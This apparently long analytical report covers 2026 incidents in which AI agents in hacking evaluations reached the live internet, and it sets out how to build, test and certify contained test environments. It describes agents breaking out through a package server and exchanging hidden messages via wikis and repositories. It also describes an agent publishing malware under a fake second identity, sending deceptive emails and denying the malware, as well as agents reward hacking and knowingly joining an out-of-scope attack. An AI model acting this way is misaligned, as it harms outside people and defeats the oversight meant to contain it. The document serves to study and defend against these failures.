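The developers' statements only partly support Irregular's claim that all the disclosures go back to a "single evaluation scenario". Anthropic's account of the Opus 4.7 incident and OpenAI's account of its case both include the matching company name, so those two very probably share a cause. The link to Meta's case depends on Irregular's word. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that an Irregular spokesperson called it the "exact same" environment issue. But Anthropic says that its three incidents came from three different scenarios. All three involved the unintended internet connection,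 and fixing one company name would not have prevented the other two.

Irregular published its account before Google confirmed its case. The account mentions one real domain and one other site with a similar name, which is hard to reconcile with the three companies in the Gemini case. It is therefore unclear whether Google's cases had the same cause.

CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that Irregular gives few details of how it fixed the problem. The firm argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, and that monitoring is hard because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design. Justin Elze, a security executive quoted by the cybersecurity news site The Record, found the argument about monitoring confusing because monitoring is "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing".

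Irregular is right to deny that any model escaped its sandbox, since there was no working barrier to break. It told The Record that there had been no sophisticated cyber action either. That description fits the attack on the little-known domain better than it fits what Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5 tried to get a phone number, found an email provider that didn't require one, and opened an account to publish its package.

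METR (2026), another evaluator, said at the end of August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Agents that had permission to go online

From 25 to 28 July, UK AISI ran two hacking challenges with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' hacking filters switched off. UK AISI reported 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts, according to Willison's quotation from its technical paper. Most involved Mythos 5, and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

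In the worst case, Mythos 5 mistook a real open-source project for part of its task and tried to add malicious code to it. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and submitted the change. It then created a second account, posing as another person, to endorse the change, and sent deceptive emails to the project's maintainers. When someone warned publicly that the code contained malware, the agent denied it. The institute believes the attempts failed and did no real-world harm, although the agent briefly had access to the sandbox of an outsider who was testing the agent's code.

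The test environment was open, so these numbers can't give an escape rate, which is the share of runs in which an agent breaks out of a closed environment. They also don't give the share of runs affected, because one run can contain several actions. That share would be 16% if each of the 19 actions came from a different one of the 122 runs, but 8% if, for example, ten runs produced all 19.

Even if the share is correct, it measures only how often these models misused a connection they had been given, on these two challenges and without their usual filters. It can't be compared with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, because many of those 141,006 runs may never have had a live connection. It also can't be used to predict what the same models would do behind a barrier, which they would first have to get through.

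### Cases that came out in the autumn

Later disclosures covered more than hacking tests. In September, Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors reported that OpenAI agents doing web research had edited public wikis and used them to exchange thousands of messages over several weeks. Three of the four then reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said it had found edits, heavy traffic and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool.

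The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June. The portal held aggregate data, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September, 14 weeks after it happened, and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it.

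OpenAI disclosed the next day that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, but said it had found no evidence of a compromise. Transluce reported a failed attempt, apparently by OpenAI's agents, to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. It later reported failed attempts to hack Canada's national archives, but could not confidently trace them to OpenAI.

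On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false online tip for the Philadelphia police about an unsolved killing. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on random webpages. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it. *The New York Times*, quoted by Willison, reported that Anthropic's agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which did not process them.

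The wiki edits and the false tip were overreach, because the agents were meant to work on the web. It is less clear how the agents behind the Medicare and RubyGems intrusions got online.

The full number of incidents is probably much larger. California's complaint alleges more than 80 at OpenAI alone. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of reporting by *Fortune*, gives more than 100 across the leading developers. The two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident.

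### The main cases compared

| Case | Intended isolation | Actual connection | What the model had been told | Detection | Known harm | Time to disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | No internet; packages through an internal server | Agents broke out through that server | To exploit a given flaw | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI | Production machines compromised; private code taken | 8 days after the attack ended |
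| Anthropic, with Irregular | No internet | Online by mistake | It was in a simulation without internet | Anthropic's review of old runs | Three organisations breached; malware on 15 systems | 6 days after discovery; at least 3 months after the first run |
| OpenAI, with Irregular | No internet | Online by mistake | It had no internet | Unclear | A real website exploited | Public by 5 August; test date unclear |
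| Meta, with Irregular | No internet | Online by mistake | Unclear | Unclear | One company hacked | Public by 5 August; test date unclear |
| Google, with Irregular | Unclear | Online | Unclear | Unclear; Google knew by July | Protected systems at three companies accessed | About 4 months after the tests |
| UK AISI | None | Online on purpose | To break into a simulated network | An outsider flagged the malware publicly | None known beyond brief access to an outsider's sandbox | 8 days after the tests ended |

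The entries for the four developers that used Irregular are based on statements by those developers and by Irregular. The Hugging Face entry is the only one with separate accounts from the victim and from outside investigators.

### Failures of models or of environments?

Anthropic argues that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the scaffolding and test setup around the model. The models had instructions to attack a target, a false assurance that nothing around them was real, and no limits on where to look. Irregular similarly says that its incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model.

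OpenAI measured better behaviour in its production ChatGPT setup, which also suggests that surroundings affect how models behave. OpenAI describes some of this work as preliminary, and no outsider has confirmed it.

The scoring may have encouraged the attack on Hugging Face. Financiarul reports that Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found a flaw in how OpenAI's test graded its agents. An agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so cheating couldn't lower its grade.

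A false belief about the environment can't excuse every case, though. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacking Hugging Face realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents cheat. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly took part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were at most a few per cent of the total, but most of the others may never have seen the board.

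Mythos 5's behaviour at UK AISI is also hard to blame on a misconfiguration, because the connection was deliberate. Anthropic reviewed the case in October and found the model "very difficult to shift" from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people, the Associated Press reports. This finding is stronger evidence than most company statements, because it reflects badly on Anthropic's own product and is hard to reconcile with the explanation the company had given for its incidents in July.

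Models in similar situations behaved differently, which is the best evidence that the model makes a difference. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, while Anthropic's research model stopped, and Google says Gemini did too. Anthropic considers its own cases consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, and a single run by the research model can't show how reliably it would stop.

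In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts much of the case against its models and calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Its technical report also shows why it is hard to separate the model's contribution from the environment's. Agents sometimes earned rewards in training for exploiting faults in their environments, and they probed for such faults increasingly often during at least one training run. The research model had trained while the first message board and an unintended route to the internet were available. Training in a poorly contained environment in the spring probably contributed to its breakout in July.

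I think this makes the training environment as important as the test environment. A better sandbox would have kept the July agents away from Hugging Face, but it would not have removed habits they had already learned. Anthropic has evidence of the same effect. After it repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes, the model became more likely to break rules in new simulations, including by attacking systems outside its task.

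*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS, emphasizes how staff responded. OpenAI's monitoring had led them to the evaluation on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but they let it continue.

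## Building and checking a contained test environment

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that it had tested and validated its sandbox before agents broke out of it in July. An assurance that the environment is isolated is therefore not enough to approve a dangerous-capability test. The approver also needs to know what routes out exist, what blocks each one, who would notice an attempt and who can end the run.

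Based on the incidents, Siddik recommends that before a run, operators list and test every egress path, record the permitted targets, limit credentials and tools to those targets, and make sure the person running the test can stop it. Siddik does not claim that any one of these checks would have prevented the incidents.

### How much isolation a model needs

It is safer to design the sandbox for the most capable model the test could reveal than to rely on the previous model's score, because nobody yet knows how capable the new model is. For example, a test of whether a model can find unknown software flaws needs a sandbox that can withstand a model with that ability.

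The most basic choice is how to separate the agent from the host, the computer it runs on. A container is a walled-off part of the host that uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the agent has less of the host to attack. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code that a model writes.

A virtual machine can fail too. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. Network controls outside the machine blocked the connection. They were useful because they didn't depend on the virtual machine, but they left open a route through the package server, which the agent used instead.

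OpenAI found that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its sandbox. Evaluators should therefore review the sandbox's isolation whenever they raise the token budget to get a model's best performance.

Impossible tasks add to the risk. In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to compromise the package server to fetch them. An approver can ask the test team to show that each task is solvable with the tools supplied and that an agent can report a broken task and stop.

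Anthropic's pre-release tests now deliberately include a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted scope. A model that goes out of scope in this exercise needs stronger isolation in later tests. Good behaviour is weaker evidence that a model doesn't need it, and Anthropic cautions that a model's most worrying behaviour remains hard to find before release.

### Finding every way out

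An egress path can pass through several systems, so an engineer has to follow each permitted connection to the next system, check what that system can reach, and continue until the chain ends. The resulting list of systems should include package servers, web caches, shared storage, cloud services, private links to other networks, and the systems that collect logs or score answers. It should also include any service that two agents can both write to, because they could use it to exchange messages.

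For each path, the approver should ask which task needs it and who can change its rules. If no task needs it, the engineers should remove it.

A list of permitted destinations is safer than a list of forbidden ones, but it can still be too broad. EDRM (2026) reports that an overly permissive list let a model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, act outside the limits of its cybersecurity test. If a test needs one file from a large public site, copying the file into the sandbox is safer than permitting access to the whole site.

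Some newer designs give the sandbox only one network path out. *Airlock* (2026) describes OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents in isolation. A supervisor program outside the sandbox checks each connection the agent requests and opens the approved ones itself. An outer barrier blocks every other network path. Engineers then have only one path to inspect, but a flaw in the supervisor could open it to unapproved connections, as flaws in OpenAI's package server did.

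OpenAI's answer is two layers of network control, one at the sandbox and another across the wider computing cluster. The benefit depends on how independent the layers are. If each layer would fail against 1 in 100 determined attempts and the failures are independent, both would fail in 1 attempt in 10,000. But if half of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, such as one administrator login that controls both, both would fail in about 1 in 200. An approver should therefore ask what the two layers share.

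### Credentials, tools and targets

Each run should have its own credentials that work only on the permitted targets and expire when the run ends. OpenAI's agents built their first message board without exploiting a software flaw, because their shared login to the package server already let them write files. In the 20 July cleanup, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

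Limiting the credentials given to an agent is not enough if it can reach the internet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used passwords and access keys that other people had accidentally left online.

Tools need the same limits. An agent that only has to read a database should have a read-only tool, and a network scanner should accept only addresses inside the test environment.

Invented companies need names that cannot lead to real ones, as shown by the test in which Irregular's fictional company matched a real domain. Internet standards reserve endings such as ".test" and ".example" for this purpose, so nobody can register a public website under them. However, a model may infer from these endings that it is being tested. If that would spoil the result, the evaluator can register a realistic domain and keep control of it. Only checking that a name is free is weaker, because someone could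 register it later.

The evaluator should then save a record of the run. SC Media lists what it should contain:

- the version of the environment;
- the network rules in force;
- the permitted targets;
- the model and its safeguards;
- whether other customers shared the system;
- the dates;
- a reference to the stored evidence.

Whoever checks the environment should read the network rules from the running system, because a design document would have shown Irregular's environment as offline. Traffic logs should be kept on a system the agent can't alter, so that investigators can use them later.

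### Scoring the layers of isolation

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, the March 2026 draft mentioned earlier as the closest match to a standard for a single sandbox, grades each of its seven layers for strength from 0 to 4. It is an open project by one blogger and software developer, and no standards body has adopted it. In *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, georgebuilds describes it as version 1.0, "pending community review", with 26 products scored so far. According to TechRadar, nearly all of those scores come from reading documentation, with little hands-on testing.

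The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines the grades:

- **0:** nothing enforces the limit.
- **1:** the agent can ignore or bypass the limit.
- **2:** separate software enforces the limit. The agent can't switch it off from inside, but an operator can change it.
- **3:** the operating system's kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can weaken it during the session.
- **4:** the resource is absent from the sandbox, or hardware separates the agent from it.

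A second scale, from 0 to 3, grades how finely an operator can adjust each control. The table below scores an invented environment for strength only.

| Layer | What the environment has | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | A small virtual machine with its own kernel | 4 |
| Resources | Processor, memory and disk limits fixed when the machine starts | 4 |
| Files | A separate disk with none of the host's files | 4 |
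| Network | A setting that asks programs to use a filtering server, which they can ignore | 1 |
| Credentials | An outside service that adds passwords to approved requests, so the agent never sees them | 4 |
| Permitted actions | A separate program that checks each action against written rules | 2 |
| Observation | Full logs of network traffic, system activity and tool use | 3 |

Any program that ignores the setting can connect to the internet directly, and the virtual machine does not prevent this. The average of 22 ÷ 7, or about 3.1 out of 4, therefore makes the containment look stronger than it is.

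This weakness shows up under the taxonomy's rules because they check the layers that matter for each of seven threats. Stopping data theft, for example, requires at least 2 for files, network and credentials. The invented environment fully addresses only three threats: effects that outlast the sandbox, escape to the host, and exhaustion of the host's resources. It only partly addresses the other four (data theft, compromised software supplies, destructive actions and movement into other systems) because they all depend on the network layer.

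Raising the network score from 1 to 2 would move the average only from 3.1 to 3.3, but all seven threats would then count as addressed. An environment that scored 3 for computing and 2 for everything else would also address all seven, with an average of just 2.1. An approver should therefore look at the lowest score before the average.

Even a network score of 2 is too low for testing a strong hacking model. Based on public information, TechRadar rates OpenAI's network boundary at about 2, and that boundary failed. A test that needs no connection can score 4 by running without a network device.

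The scores have other weaknesses. They grade the type of control, so a control with a serious undiscovered flaw scores the same as a sound one. A strong network filter can also score 3 while allowing access to a package server that connects to the outside, so the list of egress paths has to come first. The taxonomy suggests combining products by taking the higher score at each layer, but that overstates the protection if the stronger product covers only some of the traffic.

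TechRadar points out that no layer covers what happens after containment fails, and that the observation score doesn't account for how quickly an alert reaches a person. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) argues more broadly that isolation mechanisms can support a claim that something is isolated, but that other claims need further evidence. For instance, perfect scores would not show that the test measures the right skill.

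### How realistic the test can be

UK AISI and Irregular want internet access for some tests because some capabilities appear only when a model can go online. OpenAI explains that UK AISI's agents were meant to find their own tools. Without a connection, a test can underestimate a model that is good at looking things up.

But internet access can distort test results. The US standards agency NIST warns that agents with flexible tools, such as code execution or internet access, can solve tasks in ways the evaluator didn't intend.

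| Option | What it can measure | What it misses | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full disconnection | Skill with the tools and information supplied | Finding new tools or researching a target | A connection that nobody listed |
| Simulated internet, with invented sites and services | Searching, choosing tools, and attacking or deceiving invented people | The variety of the real web; the model may spot the fake | An invented name that matches a real site, if isolation fails |
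| Recorded copies of real pages and software | Research using real material | Anything that needs a live reply or newer information | Copies that contain the answers; a server that fetches missing pages live |
| Supervised live access | Work close to real conditions | Exact repetition, because the web changes | Harm to people who never agreed to take part |

Evaluators can often use recorded copies of pages and tools instead of a live connection. Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 tasks when disconnected and 22 of 40 with a library of these copies. The library raised the success rate by 25 percentage points, and the evaluator can report that the benefit of live replies was not measured.

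The copies of web pages have to be on a server that can't forward requests to the live internet. OpenAI had an internal web cache, but in May agents used it to reach live websites and create a repository on Hugging Face with someone else's exposed access key. OpenAI now limits high-risk workloads to a cached internet service. Other research can fetch live pages only after case-by-case approval.

Supervised live access should be the last choice for a hacking test of a model whose refusals have been removed. It is easiest to justify when the question depends on live replies and the agent needs to reach only a few destinations. In UK AISI's worst case, the agent opened accounts, published files and sent messages. The system should block these actions automatically, because a supervisor who reads the log afterwards can't protect people outside the test.

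### Why telling a model that it is offline is not a control

Telling a model in its prompt that it has no internet access does not cut off that access. In Anthropic's incidents, the false statement probably made matters worse, because it gave a model that came across a real company a reason to treat that company as part of the exercise.

The prompt should describe the environment accurately, name the permitted targets, and tell the model to stop and report anything that might be real. OpenAI's results with its production setup suggest that instructions and surrounding software can greatly reduce bad behaviour. These measures still leave some risk when an evaluator launches many agents. If 5% of agents would attack outside systems and better instructions cut that rate a hundredfold, about ten of 20,000 agents would still attack.

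### Watching and stopping the run

Even a strong boundary needs monitoring, because it may have a flaw that nobody has found. Monitoring can also detect failed attempts to escape, which are a warning that the model is looking for a flaw.

False alarms take time to check, especially in hacking tests. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 runs a day, staff spend 50 hours checking the 100 false alarms at 30 minutes each. Tripwires, which are decoys such as a password or file that no legitimate task needs, help because any use of one deserves attention. OpenAI has said it is adding them.

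OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the assessment after it knew what the agents had done and had used that knowledge to make its monitors better at detecting such behaviour. A fairer test would use a kind of escape attempt that the monitors' designers hadn't seen.

The approver should know who can stop the run and who their deputy is for nights and weekends. The person who can stop the run needs written grounds for doing so and the authority to act without asking the team whose results depend on the test. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue. They would have had less to judge if a rule had said that any unexplained contact across the boundary ends the run.

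Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. That allows up to an hour in total, about the time Mythos 5's malicious package took to reach real systems. It is therefore safer to stop the work automatically when a model makes contact with the outside world, and let people decide afterwards whether to restart.

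Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people alerted don't respond. Staff should be able to use any such mechanism even if the agent has taken over the test machines.

### Testing the boundary before the run and after each change

Before the first run, an engineer should start a harmless program inside the sandbox and have it try every path on the list. Each attempt should target a server the test team controls. The attempt should fail, the monitor should raise an alarm, and the alarm should reach the person who can stop the run. Checking only that the connection fails would miss a broken monitor. The engineer should also trigger the stop and time how long it takes.

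The check has to use the same settings as the real test. Network rules in OpenAI's research environment varied with the dataset and the type of work, so a pass in one setup was weak evidence about another. Checking only a sample of sandboxes can also miss faults. If 2% of sandboxes start with the wrong network rules, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one. An automatic check at the start of every run would test every sandbox.

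The taxonomy comes with a free program that tests the seven layers from inside a sandbox without damaging anything. Its guide recommends running the program regularly to catch changes in configuration. The program can't detect monitoring systems outside the sandbox or assess the credential layer if there are no credentials to find.

OpenAI warns that gaps often come from human error or several changes that seem unrelated to security. A new model, a new tool, a larger token budget or a rebuilt package server, like OpenAI's in July, should trigger a new check.

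Checks of known paths can't find unknown flaws, so the evaluator also needs people or models to attack the boundary. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to do this regularly. These models need containment too, since their task is to find a way out.

### What changed after the summer of 2026

The four organisations describe changes that match many of these steps. Some were still in progress when they announced them.

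| Organisation | Changes it reports | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Virtual machines for high-risk code; two layers of network control; monitoring of models' reasoning in tool-using training and tests, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so; clearer authority to stop and restart runs | METR and Redwood's pilot review found flaws in agent monitoring; no published review of the new sandboxes known |
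| Anthropic | Automatic blocking of apparent escapes; most outbound traffic from its computing clusters cut off by default; new rules for outside testers | Review by METR planned at the end of August |
| Irregular | Fault fixed; better records of test setups; repeat checks of environments; internet access cut off | None known |
| UK AISI | Tighter internet access; real-time monitoring; a review of test design | None known |

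OpenAI has given the most detail. The security firm CrowdStrike helped it validate its findings and identify improvements, but did so as an adviser to the company. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that ended before most of the changes.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) came out on 31 August, while the company was still analysing its incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic was restarting its tests while METR's independent review was still at the planning stage. Anthropic could reasonably fix known faults without waiting for METR, but it also resumed testing before any outsider had confirmed the fixes worked.

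Irregular's changes are the hardest to assess. Semafor reports that the firm has cut off all internet access for the models it tests. According to CyberScoop, however, Irregular considers that access necessary for full testing. Customers should expect its tests to miss some abilities while access is off, and should ask which network rules applied during each run if Irregular restores access for some tests.

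## Certifying containment

As of December 2026, no scheme for certifying the containment of frontier AI test environments appears to be in operation. An evaluator's customers have to rely on its own assurance that a sandbox is sound. Irregular would have given that assurance in good faith and been wrong, because it didn't know its machines were online.

The software executive who wrote in TechRadar about looking for a standard found plenty of related material. The security group OWASP lists threats and remedies, the research organisation MITRE catalogues attack techniques, and NIST's risk framework covers how organisations govern AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, grades an agent's autonomy on a four-level scale from "Intern" to "Principal". None of these grades an individual sandbox. The draft seven-layer taxonomy does, but nobody is known to issue certificates based on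 it.

The new audits of AI companies leave the same gap. Those promised in the White House accord are voluntary. Illinois's audits are compulsory, but they check compliance with the state's own law. They begin in 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that it had not released the text. Even if the framework covers containment, outsiders can't check a sandbox against it without the text.

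### The parts of a certification scheme

A stranger can rely on a certificate only if someone has settled what it means, who may issue it and when it stops being valid.

| Part | What it settles | Position for AI containment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published standard | What the environment must withstand, and what counts as a failure | Government guidance and a draft scoring scheme; no adopted standard known |
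| Accredited assessor | Who may inspect, and who checks the inspectors | Capable firms and institutes; no accreditation for this work known |
| Defined scope | Which environment, models and tasks the certificate covers | Each operator decides; no common format |
| Tests | How well the boundary resists attack | Developers run their own |
| Repeat inspection | Whether the environment still matches the one that passed | Internal checks at OpenAI and Irregular |
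| Expiry and withdrawal | When readers should stop relying on the certificate | No certificates to expire or withdraw |

Testing is the most advanced part of certifying containment. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models continuously trying to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. This is close to what a certifier would want, except that OpenAI runs the attack, owns the environment and needs it to pass. An accredited assessor could run the same attack and publish the result.

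General standards for accrediting laboratories already exist, such as ISO/IEC 17025, which covers competence and impartiality. But accreditation bodies accredit laboratories for particular tests, and there are no agreed tests for AI containment. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors with tiers and specialist endorsements, and one of these endorsements could cover containment.

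### Models from other fields

Several older systems already match dangerous things to the places that may hold them, or grade how well a system resists attack.

| Model | What it covers | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biosafety levels 1 to 4 | Laboratory design, equipment and working practices | The institution, using federal guidance; federal inspectors for the most dangerous pathogens |
| US Department of Energy hazard categories 1 to 3 | Nuclear facilities, by how far a release could do harm | The operator proposes; the department approves the safety analysis |
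| Accreditation of secure government facilities | Rooms for highly classified intelligence | A government accrediting official |
| Common Criteria | The security of an IT product, in a stated version and configuration | A licensed laboratory tests; a national body certifies |
| RAND's security levels 1 to 5 | Protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft | Nobody; the levels are recommendations |

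Biosafety offers the most useful structure. Laboratories assess both the organism and the planned work before choosing a biosafety level. Under the American guidance, they test a level 3 facility every year and after any significant modification. Work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins also needs a federal registration, which lasts at most three years and covers only the named agents, activities and location. A containment certificate for AI could have almost the same limits. But an AI system, unlike a virus, might learn from error messages, try another way out, or leave instructions for other systems. A barrier that is reliable in a laboratory would therefore fail against an AI that looked for its weak point.

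The Department of Energy bases its categories on whether an unmitigated release could cause harm beyond the site, across the site or only in the immediate area. Operators compare the amount of radioactive material with published thresholds. They must also check proposed changes against the approved safety analysis, and get the department's approval for changes that go beyond it. AI test environments need a similar rule, but their hazard is harder to measure. An operator can measure plutonium before work begins, whereas an evaluator runs the test to find out what the model can do. The same model also becomes more dangerous with a larger token budget, better tools or other agents to work with.

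Secure government facilities are designed mainly to keep outsiders from entering or listening, and the people who work inside them have been vetted. In an AI sandbox, the untrusted model is already inside, and the evaluator has given it tools.

In a Common Criteria evaluation, the laboratory grades the attacker a product can resist by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack would take. A sandbox certificate should specify the attacker the sandbox can resist in the same way. However, the Common Criteria scale was designed around human attackers, whose time and skill are scarce, and an evaluator who runs a thousand copies of a capable model supplies plenty of both. Common Criteria's best-known grades, the evaluation assurance levels, instead rate how thorough the evaluation was, so a higher grade doesn't necessarily mean a stronger product.

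RAND's levels also describe attackers, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a *Financial Times* report that the two companies are at or just below level 3. The report cites two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. A certificate would replace such hearsay with a signed finding. The levels would still be a poor measure of a sandbox. A limit on outgoing data can greatly slow the theft of a huge file of weights, but it may not stop a command of a few hundred characters, which may be enough to break into a stranger's server.

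### Proposals made in 2026

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), published without a named author or sponsor, is the proposal closest to the biosafety and nuclear models. It would have NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would check them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would have full access to facilities and models to check that the safeguards match each model's risk.

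These levels rate only models, so a containment scheme would also need someone to decide what kind of sandbox each level requires and to inspect it. Another problem is that the evaluator must test a model to learn its level but needs the level to choose a safe place for the test. The evaluator could assume the highest plausible level at first and relax the containment only if the results justify it.

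In its August blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes starting with binding federal standards and government examiners, and adding accredited private verifiers only when there is a robust market that can resist capture. The blueprint uses an invented developer called Unicorn to show how testing might work. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before using a new model internally, and specialists from a national laboratory evaluate the model in an isolated setting under government control.

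A government test site would spare each developer from building its own. But a single fault there could affect tests of every developer's models, as happened with Irregular's customers, so the site would also need outside inspection. The Federation of American Scientists' objection to the NSA director's double role would apply here too. The federation prefers an arrangement like FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors examine a service and government agencies decide whether to authorise it.

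Russia has a draft concept for testing grounds that would simulate threats and real operating conditions. Inc. Russia reports that a government working group prepared it in late October. Independent laboratories would test AI systems there, and systems that passed could receive "trusted" status. For agents, the laboratories would examine access rights, resistance to altered instructions and whether actions can be undone. The digital ministry describes the concept as advisory, and the legal force of the laboratories' findings is undecided.

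Under the draft, a finding would apply only to the tests performed and would not guarantee the system's later safety. The laboratory would be responsible for its methods and the accuracy of its results, and the system's owner would be responsible for how the system is used and for the remaining risks. A containment scheme could divide responsibility the same way. But the laboratories would certify the systems they test, and nothing in Inc. Russia's account suggests that anyone would certify the containment of the testing grounds.

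### What 30,000 clean runs prove

A standard might require that breaches occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. If every run has the same probability p of a breach and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no breach in n runs is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the assessor needs enough runs that a clean record would have only a 5% chance at the forbidden rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

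When p is 1 in 10,000, n is 29,956, or about 30,000 clean runs. An assessor whose plan allows for one breach needs about 47,000 runs. A thousand clean runs support only a claim that the breach rate is below about 1 in 330. An environment that just meets the standard could still have about ten breaches in every 100,000 runs.

The formula makes containment look better understood than it is. Anthropic's six breaches in 141,006 runs would pass this standard, because a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce six or fewer only about 1% of the time. But some of those runs took place in environments mistakenly connected to the internet, and the low rate mostly reflected how seldom models used the connection to attack someone.

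**Shared faults.** Runs on the same environment are not independent evidence about how it was built. An assessor who performs 1,000 runs on each of 30 separately built copies has 30,000 runs, but has checked only 30 builds for faults that affect a whole build. If none has such a fault, then by the same formula up to about 10% of builds could still have one. If all 30 copies come from one faulty template, even 30 overstates the number of independent checks. SC Media points out that a customer can also define the scope of its own test correctly and still inherit the evaluator's fault.

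Agents can also make runs dependent on one another by communicating. In July, OpenAI's agents used the package server to share what they had learned, so one agent's discovery changed the odds for hundreds of others.

An agent that solves its task without approaching the boundary hasn't tested it. If only 1 run in 100 includes a serious attempt to get out, 30,000 runs contain about 300 attempts. If none of them succeeds, the assessor can claim only that fewer than about 1% of attempts would succeed. Assessors should therefore direct agents to attack the boundary, and should count the attempts.

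Suppose an escape takes five steps, and a model has a 10% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of an escape is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000, well within the standard. A more capable model with a 30% chance at each step escapes about once in 410 runs, since 0.3^5 is 0.00243. Tripling the chance of completing each step makes an escape 243 times as likely. The old model's clean record, however long, is no evidence of how often the new one will escape.

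### What a sound certificate would state

Because of these weaknesses, the certificate should specify the strongest attacker the assessor used, including the model's score on a stated hacking test, the token budget, the tools and the number of agents. It should also identify the exact configuration and give the number of builds and the number of attempts separately. An invented certificate might read as follows.

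| Item | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| Capability covered | Models that complete no more than 20 of the 32 steps in a stated network attack, with refusals off, up to 50 agents and 100 million tokens per agent |
| Configuration | Build 14; no live internet; a read-only package store and a log collector as the only connections |
| Evidence | 3,000 directed escape attempts across 60 separately built copies; no breach |
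| Expiry | Three months after the test |
| Changes that void it | A more capable model; a larger budget; more agents; a new tool, connection or shared service; any change to the network rules; a rebuilt component |
| Not covered | Flaws that no attempt found; theft of model weights; whether the evaluation measures the right skill |
| Responsibility | The assessor, its funder, and the person who must report a breach |

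If the attempts were independent, this evidence would support a breach rate below 0.1% per attempt by attackers of this strength. The 60 builds would support only the claim that fewer than about 5% of builds have a fault the tests could reveal. Both figures are less impressive than "1 in 10,000" but easier to defend.

A model may turn out to be stronger than the attacker its containment was certified to withstand. To limit this risk, the evaluator can start with easier tasks in a fully disconnected environment and stop when the model reaches the certified limit. Continuing would require containment certified against a stronger attacker.

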